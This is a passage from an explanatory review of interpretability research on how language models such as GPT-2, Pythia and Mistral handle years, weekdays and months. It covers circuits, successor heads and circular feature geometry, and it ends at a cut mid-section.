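Other researchers have since used Hanna and colleagues' circuit as a benchmark for faster search methods, which don't all select the same components.

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) splits a head's output into its average over a set of contrasting prompts and its deviation from that average. It then tracks both parts forward through the network to measure how strongly the deviation affects later components or the final answer. The method builds the circuit backward from the output, adding the most influential heads and then removing unnecessary ones.

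On the year task, the heads it selected scored a probability difference of 76.1%, compared with 76.8% for the manually discovered heads in the same test and 81.7% for the full model. Both sets of heads were tested with all 12 MLPs. The original circuit used only a few of the MLPs at the last token and scored 72.7%, so some of the gap between that circuit and the full model probably comes from the MLPs it leaves out.

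O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, found a much larger circuit. They trained a small sparse autoencoder on the outputs of GPT-2's attention heads for just ten prompts. Half the prompts were normal and half described impossible spans, such as a competition that lasts from 1523 to a year beginning with 14. They recorded the most active feature for each head and prompt, and included a head in the circuit if enough of its features appeared only with the normal prompts.

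This procedure selected 29 heads, while the reference version of the manual circuit had nine. On 100 test prompts, the 29 heads scored 76.5%, the nine heads 71.3% and the full model 77.0%. Sets of 29 heads from outside the larger circuit scored −37.9% on average, so size alone does not explain its score.

Several of the additional heads are in layers 10 and 11, where Hanna and colleagues attribute the work to MLPs. O'Neill and Bui suggest that their method may credit heads with work that MLPs do, since it examines only heads. They leave open whether these late heads help with the task. When they used 01 prompts instead of impossible spans as the contrasting prompts, their method agreed less well with the reference circuit, probably because the circuit stays active on 01 prompts.

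Hsu and colleagues use a version of the reference circuit with eight heads, while O'Neill and Bui count nine. The eighth head in the eight-head version is one of the two that the original paper added only for lists of increasing years.

### How closely the circuit matches the model

A circuit can score well on a task and still leave out part of the mechanism or include parts that do nothing. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these concerns into three strict statistical tests:

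- **Equivalence:** on a randomly chosen prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the full model is to outscore the circuit.
- **Independence:** with the circuit disabled, the scores of the remaining network should have no statistical relationship to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant connection that the researchers added at random.

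The year circuit failed all three tests. About half of its connections are unnecessary, since the researchers could remove them without making the circuit a worse match for the full model. Its failure on the independence test means that some information relevant to the task lies outside the circuit.

But the year circuit matched the full model significantly better than random circuits 90% as large as the entire model. Even a random circuit that large can omit a connection that the task depends on. The year circuit evidently includes the most important connections, along with many that make little difference.

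Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the usual test of whether a circuit is necessary, which gives the wrong start year only to the circuit. This disrupted GPT-2 more than giving the wrong start year to the whole network did, which is hard to explain if the disruption simply measures how much of the mechanism a circuit contains. They attribute the result to quirks of the test prompts and warn against judging a circuit by this test alone.

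These scores all summarize many prompts, so they could hide cases where the circuit behaves differently from the full model. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the worst cases. It paired each of a thousand normal prompts with each of a thousand 01 prompts, using the normal prompt for the circuit and the 01 prompt for the rest of GPT-2. For each of the million pairs, it calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's probabilities and the full model's. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

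The year circuit averaged 2.09, with a maximum of 5.31. Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing names did much worse, with an average of 5.15 and a maximum of 14.64. In the year circuit's ten worst cases, its most likely answer still matched GPT-2's.

Those worst cases combine a late start year, such as 94, with an 01 prompt. Only 95 to 99 are valid after 94, but the components outside the circuit receive 01 as the start year, which allows almost any ending. This mismatch explains the errors, so they aren't evidence that GPT-2 uses a different method for some dates. The average divergence is still well above zero, so the circuit reproduces GPT-2's choice of answer better than it reproduces the probabilities.

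These studies give little reason to expect a single correct list of components. The list depends on the contrasting prompts, whether researchers count heads or individual connections, whether they keep all the MLPs, and how much performance loss they accept. The studies agree more on the main route, which runs from attention heads to late MLPs. The number of heads on the list doesn't show whether those MLPs store a table or compare numbers.

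### Other model sizes and stages of training

GPT-2 small is one model at the end of one training run. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the year task in Pythia, a family of open models, each with 154 copies saved at different points in training. They tested the behaviour of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and searched for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion.

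All the models except the smallest learned the task at roughly the same rate and reached similar final scores. The ability appeared soon after the models had read about 2 billion of their 300 billion training tokens. Two kinds of attention head, induction heads and successor heads, emerged at around the same time. Induction heads continue a repeated pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. Successor heads make the model more likely to predict the next item in a sequence, such as 12 after 11.

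The heads responsible for a task can change during training even when the model's performance doesn't. In the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, head 9 in layer 5 was the main successor head for much of training but lost this behaviour near the end, as head 0 in layer 11 began to show more of it. A list of heads found in one checkpoint can therefore be wrong for a later one.

Larger models also had larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that retained at least 80% of each model's performance, and the number of heads and MLPs in it correlated with model size at 0.9. They tested whether the method stayed the same across training and model sizes, but only on the name-choosing task. On the year task, their detailed measurements cover attention heads, whereas GPT-2 compares years mainly in its MLPs. The Pythia results show that models of different sizes acquire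 the skill at a similar stage and with similar kinds of heads, but they don't show whether the models' MLPs compare years in the same way.

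## How does a model name the next weekday or month?

Only Tuesday comes right after Monday, whereas GPT-2 can choose from dozens of valid end years for a war that began in 1732. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found that a single successor head can supply the next item in several kinds of sequence, turning Monday into Tuesday, March into April and 7 into 8. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

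### Testing a head without a sentence

Attention heads don't copy vectors unchanged. A head multiplies what it reads by a fixed matrix before adding the result to the residual stream, and this matrix can turn a vector for one token into a vector that raises the score of another. Researchers can therefore test the matrix on its own. They take the starting vector for Monday, pass it through the model's first MLP, multiply it by the head's matrix and apply the unembedding. If $x_t$ is the vector for token $t$ after the first MLP, $W$ is the head's matrix and $u_k$ is the stored vector for token $k$ in the unembedding, the head's score for $k$ is

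$$\text{score}(t \to k) = u_k \cdot W x_t.$$

Gould and colleagues ran this test on eight kinds of sequence, including numerals, number words, weekdays, months and letters. A head succeeded on the token "Monday" if it scored "Tuesday" higher than any other weekday. To count as a successor head, it had to succeed on more than half of the tokens.

This test is lenient because it compares each answer only with other members of the same sequence. A head could pass the test for Monday while giving an unrelated word a higher score than Tuesday, and other components would then have to remove that word. The test also skips attention, so it can't show whether the head attends to the right token in a real sentence. The researchers checked one natural setting, numbered lists, and in all 64 lists the successor head they tested contributed more to the next number than any other head.

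Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported a preliminary replication in an 18-layer model, using a stricter test. The successor had to score higher than the tokens of every sequence in the test, so "2" had to outscore "two" and "February" as well as "3". The best head passed for about 80% of tokens and the second best for about 60%. The researchers then ablated each head in turn while the model continued whole sequences. The three highest-scoring heads ranked first, third and fifth by the damage their removal caused, so the matrix test had identified heads that the model uses.

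### Features for the last digit

A successor head might store each token's successor separately, or it might use features that many tokens share. To find out, Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output vectors of the first MLP. Some of the directions it learned respond to all numbers with the same last digit, such as 7, 17 and 27. The researchers call these mod-10 features, because the last digit is the remainder after division by 10. With these features, a head can use the same rule to go from 27 to 28 and from 47 to 48. Going from 29 to 30 requires something more, because the tens digit also changes.

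The researchers tested the features by editing them. If the input is 23 and they replace the feature for 3 with the one for 6, the head should favour 27 instead of 24. These edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers from 20 to 29. They worked in 53% of cases for months, where replacing 3 with 6 might make March lead to July. They failed for weekdays and letters.

These success rates apply only to edits that replace a digit with a larger one. Edits to a smaller digit didn't work. Successor heads may have a general bias against going backward, since Anthropic also found that its best head almost always lowers the scores of items earlier in the same sequence.

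The result for months is well above what random guessing would give, so months and numbers probably share part of their representation. Other findings fit this. Gould and colleagues separated a token's position in its sequence from the type of sequence, and combining "month" with "2" gave a vector that decodes as February. In Anthropic's model, the best head's response to "1" also raised the scores for "two", "second" and "February". The head seems to move one place forward while only weakly tracking which sequence it is in.

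But a code based on tens suits the calendar badly, because November (11) has the same last digit as January (1), and December (12) has the same last digit as February (2). Something else in the vector has to distinguish the months in each pair.

### After Sunday and December

A head could have a high average score and still fail at every wrap-around, since it would get six of seven weekdays and eleven of twelve months right. Some probe results show signs of trouble near the end of a cycle. Gould and colleagues trained a probe to read the remainder after division by 10 (mod 10) for weekdays and months, and it gave wrong answers for January, December, Friday, Saturday and Sunday. Probes for mod 7 and mod 12, which would match the cycles of weekdays and months, did worse than the mod-10 probe.

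*Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, an earlier blog post by Gould, Ho and colleagues, gives the most direct evidence on wrap-around. They gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" and applied the logit lens to every head. Only head 1 in layer 9 ranked the right weekday above the other six on all seven prompts, including the one that starts from Sunday. The same head ranked the right month first for eleven of the twelve months, and no head did so for all twelve. It is also one of the heads in the year circuit that Hanna and colleagues found.

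The researchers then tried to build the smallest network that could do the task. They kept the first MLP, head 1 in layer 9, and head 3 in layer 10, which mostly copies the day named in the prompt. They forced both heads to attend only to that day. This network got five of the seven days right. After Monday it predicted "Tuesday" without the leading space, which is a different token, and after Sunday the score of Sunday itself was too high. When they added MLP 9, which lowers the score of the day in the prompt, the network got all seven right.

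The network built for weekdays also worked for months. It correctly gave January after December, and its only miss was "Aug" instead of "August" after July. So a very small part of GPT-2 can handle the wrap-around, at least for a single step.

That success doesn't require modular arithmetic. A model could instead store a list of pairs, in which "December, January" is an entry like any other, so the end of the year is no harder than the middle.

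### Circuits shared by numbers and months

Naming the day after a given weekday requires only one input token, but continuing "February, March, April" also requires the model to detect that the items form a sequence. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) looked for the components that GPT-2 small uses to continue sequences of numerals, number words and months. Their prompts place the items among other words, as in a list of people and their birth months. All the sequences stay between 1 and 12, or January and December, so none wraps around.

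They measured performance as the logit of the correct next item minus the logit of the last item shown. Then they removed components one at a time by replacing each one's output with its average over prompts with scrambled sequences. They kept only the components needed to retain about 80% of the original performance, which gave one circuit for each kind of sequence. To see how much the circuits overlap, they ran each one on all three tasks. The table gives performance as a percentage of the full model's.

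| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found for numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Found for number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Found for months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Found for choosing names (Wang and colleagues) | −7% | −16% | −9% |

GPT-2's circuits for numerals and number words continue months even better than the full model does, probably because removing the other components also removes some that work against the right answer. The months circuit, however, does poorly on numbers. GPT-2 therefore reuses much of its counting machinery to continue months, but counting also needs components that continuing months doesn't. The circuit for choosing names fails on all three tasks, so the overlap between the number and months circuits doesn't come from components that every task needs.

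The researchers could describe the roles of three attention heads that the circuits share. Head 4 in layer 4 links neighbouring members of a sequence when they are in order. Head 11 in layer 7 passes information about the sequence to the end of the prompt. Head 1 in layer 9, the successor head, then attends strongly to the most recent item. The next table shows how much performance fell when the researchers removed each of these heads, or MLP 9, from the full model.

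| Component removed | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 4 in layer 4 | 13% | 52% | 54% |
| Head 11 in layer 7 | 47% | 62% | 47% |
| Head 1 in layer 9 | 9% | 30% | 44% |
| MLP 9 | 71% | 84% | 84% |

Removing the successor head hardly affects performance on numerals in the full model, but reduces it by 35% in the smaller circuit. GPT-2 probably has backup routes for numerals, which are much more common in text than sequences of months.

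MLP 9 matters more than the successor head in all three tasks. Lan and colleagues think that MLP 9 is mainly responsible for finding the next item, and that the head may only strengthen the result. Using the logit lens, they found that the top prediction changed from the last month shown to the next month at MLP 9 in 97% of the month prompts. But Gould, Ho and colleagues describe the same MLP as one that suppresses the item already given. Both descriptions fit the change in the top prediction. After "May June July August", September was already in second place before MLP 9, so lowering August's logit would be enough to put September first. Lan and colleagues' performance measure can't distinguish between the two descriptions either, because lowering the last item's logit and raising the next one's both increase the difference between them.

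The two groups also report different results for the successor head on months, probably mainly because they score it differently. Lan and colleagues allow any token in the vocabulary, and they found that when the input is August, the head's top outputs include "eighth" and "ninth" but not September. Gould, Ho and colleagues compare months only with other months, and they found that the head ranks the right month first in eleven cases of twelve. On its own, then, the head supplies a month's position in the year more reliably than its name, and other parts of GPT-2 have to make sure that the answer is a month.

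### Successor heads in other models

Lan and colleagues found similar heads in Llama-2-7B. Removing the model's successor head (layer 20, head 17) lowered performance by 57% on numerals, 40% on number words and 27% on months. Most of the model's MLPs were also necessary, so its circuits were much larger than those in GPT-2 small.

Later work suggests that researchers can't identify these heads by where they attend. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which activates about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The prompts were five-item sequences of weekdays, months, ordinals and numbers, and the models continued 76% to 81% of them correctly. In each model, Xu ablated the five heads that attended most selectively to the latest item and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers.

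Removing the five heads lowered Pythia's score by 38 percentage points, compared with an average of 21 for removing random heads. The drop was 81 points in OLMo, compared with 58 for random heads, but only 2 in OLMoE, compared with 21. Removing a different group of heads from OLMoE, those that attend to the previous token, lowered its score by 58 points. These models may still contain successor heads, because Xu selected candidates by their attention and didn't test whether their outputs favour the next item.

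Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tested whether a model represents "next" and "previous" in a form that works across sequences. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and cycles of 16 items, such as the numbers 0 to 15 and the letters a to p. Shan subtracted the model's internal vector for a question about the number after 3 from its vector for a question about the number before 3. If the representation works across sequences, adding this difference to the vector for a question about the letter after i should move the answer from j toward h.

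This worked for numbers and letters with one wording of the prompt. It was the only one of 36 planned combinations of wording, sequences and operations to pass both rounds of testing. But the model did many of the tasks too poorly for Shan to test the transfer. Shan doesn't treat the result as evidence of a general mechanism, and the experiment didn't include weekdays or months.

### One step and many steps

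A successor head moves one place along a sequence, and it runs only once each time the model predicts a token. A model could get from August to January by writing out the months in between, using the head once for each. To do it within a single prediction, the model would need five such steps in successive layers, or another method. Llama-3.1-8B instead uses ordinary addition in base 10, which a later section describes.

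Successor heads may also help models count several months ahead. Lan and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B 43 questions about which month falls a given number of months after another, all of which it normally answered correctly. Ablating three heads from its sequence circuits, including the successor head, made 37% of the answers wrong, compared with an average of 13% for three random heads. For example, the answer for nine months after August changed from May to November. The researchers consider this relatively weak evidence because the model was sensitive to the loss of any three heads. The ablation also doesn't show what the heads contribute. They might help the model recognise the starting month without doing any of the counting.

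Even for single steps, the model may be using a list. Each head in GPT-2 small works in 64 dimensions, which is plenty of room to store seven weekday pairs and twelve month pairs separately. The best evidence against a list comes from numbers, where changing one last-digit feature changes the successor predictably. The same edits work about half the time for months and not at all for weekdays. Weekdays might still share some other structure that these edits don't affect, such as the circle in which some models arrange them.

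## Why do weekdays and months form circles inside language models?

In several language models, the internal vectors for the seven weekdays lie around a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. The months form a similar circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found these circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B using a search that wasn't limited to calendar words (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024).

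Later work suggests that weekdays and months form circles because of how often their names appear near each other in text. This is a simpler explanation than one based on modular arithmetic, though a circle would suit a model that does such arithmetic, because moving forward along it eventually leads back to the start.

### Finding circles by grouping directions

Researchers usually interpret each direction in a sparse autoencoder as one concept, but no single direction can describe a circle. Two directions could, but both would have to be active at once, and training penalises that. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn many directions spread around the circle, each active over a short arc. Neighbouring directions point almost the same way, so a researcher can find the circle by grouping similar directions.

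Engels and colleagues first tried this on artificial data containing two separate circles, and it recovered both almost exactly. Their procedure for a language model has three steps:

1. Group the autoencoder's directions by similarity. For layer 7 of GPT-2 small, this meant sorting about 25,000 directions into 1,000 clusters.
2. Run text through the model and rebuild each activation from the directions in one cluster, ignoring all the others. Skip any token that activates none of them.
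3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt vectors and plot them.

The researchers inspected about half of the GPT-2 clusters by eye. The most striking contained weekdays, months and twentieth-century years, each in order around a ring. The years are whole-year tokens such as 1945, not the two-digit endings in the year circuit. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 of roughly 2,700 clusters and found weekdays and months again, but no other clear cases.

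The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures how strongly the cluster is active. The circle's radius changes with this strength, so the full shape is closer to a cone. Mistral's circles also include some related words, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

### What makes a feature two-dimensional

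Any two unrelated directions can be plotted against each other, so a two-dimensional plot doesn't prove that a model has a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues therefore defined a feature as irreducible if it doesn't split into simpler parts.

Take a feature's coordinates in a plane, shift the origin and rotate the axes in any way, and call the new coordinates $a$ and $b$. The feature is reducible if some choice of axes makes it either separable or a mixture:

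- It is separable if $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The latitude and longitude of place names might be an example.
- It is a mixture if it combines cases that never overlap, and one group of cases varies along fewer dimensions than the whole. A model that gave each breed of dog its own direction, with only one active at a time, would have a feature of this kind.

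Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers measured how close each cluster comes to them. The separability index is

$$S(f) = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount that one coordinate reveals about the other. It is zero when they are independent. On a ring, knowing the horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions, and rotating the axes doesn't change this. A ring therefore has a high separability index, which, despite the name, means that it is hard to separate.

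The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin straight band:

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right).$$

Here $v$ and $c$ set the angle and position of the band, and $\epsilon$, which the researchers set to 0.1, sets its width relative to the spread of the points. A mixture can have a high index because many of its points can lie along one line. A ring has a low index because a straight band crosses it in only two places.

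The researchers calculated both indices in up to four planes for each GPT-2 cluster, averaged them, and ranked the clusters by $S \times (1 - M_\epsilon)$. Among the 1,000 clusters, weekdays came 9th, months 28th and years 15th.

These ranks support the visual impression, but they depend partly on the formula used to combine the indices. Another formula ranked weekdays 8th and years 12th but dropped months to 105th. Some clusters with no clear interpretation also scored highly. The definition is purely statistical, so a feature can be irreducible even if the model never uses it to answer a question.

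### How word counts produce a circle

Months that are close in the calendar tend to appear together in text. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a collection of Wikipedia articles, January appears with February and December more often than with August. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that a pattern like this is enough to produce a circle in a simple kind of language model.

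Their main assumption is that how often two words appear together depends only on the distance between them in the cycle. Monday and Tuesday would then appear together as often as Thursday and Friday, or Sunday and Monday. In the invented example below, co-occurrence is 3 for a day with itself, 2 for days one apart, 1 for days two apart and 0 for days three apart.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
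|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tue | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thu | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fri | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Sun | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The matrix is circulant, meaning each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front.

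Word-embedding models, such as word2vec, learn from co-occurrence alone. They give each word a single vector, whatever the sentence, and training adjusts the vectors so that the dot product of any two roughly matches the words' co-occurrence score. The eigenvectors of the matrix of these scores provide the vectors' coordinates. An eigenvector is a list of weights, here one for each day. Multiplying it by the matrix scales every weight by the same factor, called the eigenvalue.

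The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are always waves around the cycle. To check one, take a cosine wave that goes around the week once. From Monday to Sunday, its weights are 1, 0.623, −0.223, −0.901, −0.901, −0.223 and 0.623. Multiplying them by Monday's row gives

$$3(1) + 2(0.623) + 1(-0.223) + 0 + 0 + 1(-0.223) + 2(0.623) \approx 5.05,$$

which is 5.05 times Monday's weight of 1. Tuesday's row gives about 3.15, which is 5.05 times Tuesday's weight of 0.623, and the other rows work in the same way. The eigenvalue is therefore 5.05. For a wave that goes around the week $k$ times, it is

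$$\lambda_k = 3 + 4\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7} + 2\cos\frac{4\pi k}{7}.$$

Every wave except the constant one comes as a sine and a cosine with the same eigenvalue. Each pair places the days on a circle with radius $\sqrt{2\lambda_k/7}$.

| Wave | Eigenvalue | Radius of its circle |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, the same weight for every day | 9 | no circle |
| Once around the week | 5.05 | 1.20 |
| Twice around | 0.31 | 0.30 |
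| Three times around | 0.64 | 0.43 |

The constant wave has the largest eigenvalue, but it shifts all seven days by the same amount, so PCA removes it by subtracting the average. The two waves that complete one cycle per week account for 84% of the remaining variation. The first two principal components therefore show the days in order on a circle, with neighboring days about 51 degrees apart.

The circle dominates because co-occurrence falls gradually as days get farther apart in the week. If each day appeared equally often with the other six, the matrix would still be circulant, but all three pairs of waves would have the same eigenvalue and no circle would dominate.

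The faster waves bend the circle into additional dimensions. For months, the wave that completes two cycles a year produces a saddle shape, which researchers compare to a Pringle. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted Mistral's weekdays and months in three dimensions and found that both loops rise and fall in ways that aren't visible in a flat plot.

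### Why years form an open curve

Years don't repeat, so 1999 isn't next to 1900. The weekday co-occurrence table has high scores in the corners that link Sunday to Monday, but a table for years doesn't. Its eigenvectors are still waves, but they don't have to return to their starting values. The slowest wave mostly rises from the earliest year to the latest, while the next one falls and then rises again. Plotting these two waves against each other gives a horseshoe with the earliest and latest years at its open ends.

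Karkada and colleagues found that the years 1700 to 2020 form an open curve in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. The curve has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years that how often they appear with other years depends on more than the time between them. Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter transformer, also arranges years along an open curve, but it reads each digit as a separate token, so years that share their last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar vectors.

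The GPT-2 years that looked circular to Engels and colleagues probably form an open curve too. Modell and colleagues plotted activations from the same layer in three dimensions and found a single curve running from 1900 to 1999. The years were in nearly perfect order along it, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

But the years were unevenly spaced. Distances along the curve had a 0.99 correlation with differences in the logarithm of the number of years before GPT-2's release in 2019. By this formula, the gap between 1998 and 1999 is almost six times the gap between 1900 and 1901. If how often two years appeared together depended only on how far apart they were, those two gaps would be equal, because the series would look the same in either direction. The simplest version of the statistical account therefore explains the order of GPT-2's years but not their spacing.

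Modell and colleagues explain such shapes without using co-occurrence. They assume that, for nearby values such as 1950 and 1951, the similarity between their vectors falls as the distance between the values grows. They prove that lengths along the curve must then be proportional to distances between the values. This connects the shape of a representation to the concept behind it, but doesn't explain where the similarities come from.

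### Testing the account on real text

To measure co-occurrence, Karkada and colleagues counted pairs of words that appear within 16 words of each other in about 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together, and $P_iP_j$ is what chance would predict from how common they are, the score is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

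A pair that appears together as often as expected by chance scores 0, and a pair that appears together twice that often scores about 0.67. The scores for pairs of months fell roughly exponentially with the time between the months and formed a nearly circulant matrix. Word embeddings made from these scores placed the months around a circle, as the theory predicted.

The researchers had to treat May separately, because "may" is also a common verb. May causes the same difficulty in Gemma 2 2B. When the prompt was only the month's name, May stayed out of place at every layer, but when the prompt was "The month of the year is May", it moved toward its place on the circle through successive layers. A transformer can therefore use context to correct a distortion that word counts alone would produce.

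In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) repeated the month analysis on a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. They averaged the scores of all pairs the same number of months apart, and these averages explained 87% of the variation in the individual scores. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual positions of the months was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the names. The median step from one month to the next was 31 degrees, close to the 30 degrees expected if the months were evenly spaced around a circle.

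The same theory works outside the calendar. Storan and colleagues applied it to the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, based on symmetries in how the chords occur together, and the chords' embeddings matched this prediction with an average similarity of 0.98.

Prieto and colleagues found the circle in a small neural network, and their result also suggests why a network might benefit from it. Their autoencoder was trained to compress a list of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage into 1,000 numbers and then rebuild the list. The months formed a circle in the network's learned vectors, as they did when the researchers applied PCA directly to the word lists. Seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed toward the months they usually appear with.

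This arrangement helps when the network has few dimensions. If a passage contains "December", the overlap between the vectors for "December" and "Christmas" also raises the network's estimate for "Christmas", which is often correct. If a passage names all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancel out. When the network had more dimensions, it gave the months nearly perpendicular vectors and the circle disappeared. Language models are usually short of dimensions. GPT-2 small, for example, has about 50,000 tokens but only 768 dimensions in its residual stream.

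Karkada and colleagues also tested whether the circle depends on sentences that mention two months together. They set the score for each pair of months to zero, as though the two appeared together only as often as expected by chance, and made new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in calendar order.

The missing information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" appears more often with August, so how often a month appears with such words indicates where it falls in the year. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. A large vocabulary contains so many seasonal words that deleting the 144 scores among the months hardly affects the main waves.

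These results are strong evidence that word statistics can produce the circles, though more so for months than for weekdays. All three groups measured co-occurrence for months, and weekdays may be less regular because the weekend differs from the working week. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with about 51 degrees in an even circle.

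The proof also applies only to word-embedding models. Karkada and colleagues showed that Gemma's vectors have the predicted shape, but they didn't train a transformer on text with different month statistics to see whether its circle changed. Something else in a transformer's training could strengthen the circle or help create it.

### Circles that networks learn for arithmetic

One possibility is that a network learns a circle because a calculation requires one. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, using data in which every pair of numbers appeared together equally often. Word statistics couldn't have produced a circle from this data, but the network still learned one, storing each number as the sine and cosine of an angle.

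The network also depended on these sines and cosines. Its accuracy was 94% when the researchers removed everything else from its number vectors, but fell to 3% when they removed the sines and cosines instead. The two kinds of circle can look alike on a PCA plot. To tell them apart, Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches how often the items appear together in the data. For months it does, which suggests the circle comes from word statistics, though a model could still learn to calculate with such a circle.

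### Seven points or a continuous ring

In the statistical account, each weekday name has a position on the circle, but the space between the names need not mean anything. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that it does. In Mistral 7B, phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the vector for Monday slightly toward Sunday, and "very late" moved it toward Tuesday. This would make sense if the circle represented time continuously.

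Gupta and colleagues found a small movement of the same kind in Llama-3.1-8B. Exact clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, much less than the distance to the next day. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. The model mostly represented clock time in directions outside the plane of the weekday circle.

They also looked for vectors between the weekdays in nearly 50,000 excerpts of ordinary web text, each ending in the name of a day. At first the vectors for each day seemed to spread widely across the plane. They then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. This left seven distinct clusters, so most of the spread came from contexts that moved all the weekdays together.

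Prompts that made the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gaps between days either. They mostly moved the vector toward the centre of the circle rather than around it from one day to the other. The weekday circle therefore looks more like seven separate states in a meaningful order than a continuous range of positions. A model could use such states for arithmetic, but it could equally use them as entries in a table.

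### Circles without calendar arithmetic

Word embeddings are the clearest evidence that a circle can form without arithmetic. They are only a list of vectors, with no layers that could calculate a date, yet the vectors for the months lie in order around a circle.

GPT-2 small has layers that could use its circles, but it can't do arithmetic with weekdays or months. Engels and colleagues tested it with prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", covering every weekday with offsets of one to seven days and every month with offsets of one to twelve months. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored highest among the valid choices.

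| | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Expected from random guessing | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |

GPT-2 did no better than guessing on the calendar arithmetic questions, although its weekday and month circles are clearly visible on a plot. Work on successor heads showed that it can name the day after a given weekday, but neither that ability nor the circles let it count several days ahead. Mistral 7B has both circles and answers most of the questions correctly, but the circles alone can't explain its success, since GPT-2 has them too.

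## Does changing a point on the circle change the model's answer?

A circle of weekdays could be a by-product of word statistics, and the model might never use it. To test this, Engels and colleagues moved a weekday or month to a different point on its circle and checked whether the model's answer to a calendar question changed to match. They used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B.

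### The questions and the models' errors

The researchers used the same 49 weekday and 144 month questions that GPT-2 small had failed, such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral had answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama had answered 29 and 143.

Both models did very poorly when the researchers wrote the same sums as plain modular addition, as in "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡". Unfamiliar notation may be the cause, but the result makes it unlikely that the models answer weekday questions using a general skill at modular arithmetic.

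The two models also made different kinds of mistakes. In 30 of its 37 wrong answers, Mistral named the day or month just before the correct one, such as Friday for three days after Wednesday. It made no mistakes for offsets of one or two days, but it missed all seven questions with an offset of seven days, where the correct answer is the day in the prompt. Llama's 20 wrong weekday answers were all Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. When the starting day was Friday, it was right only for an offset of four days, where the correct answer happens to be Tuesday.

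### Moving Monday to Thursday

The experiment edits the residual stream at the token that names the day, one layer at a time:

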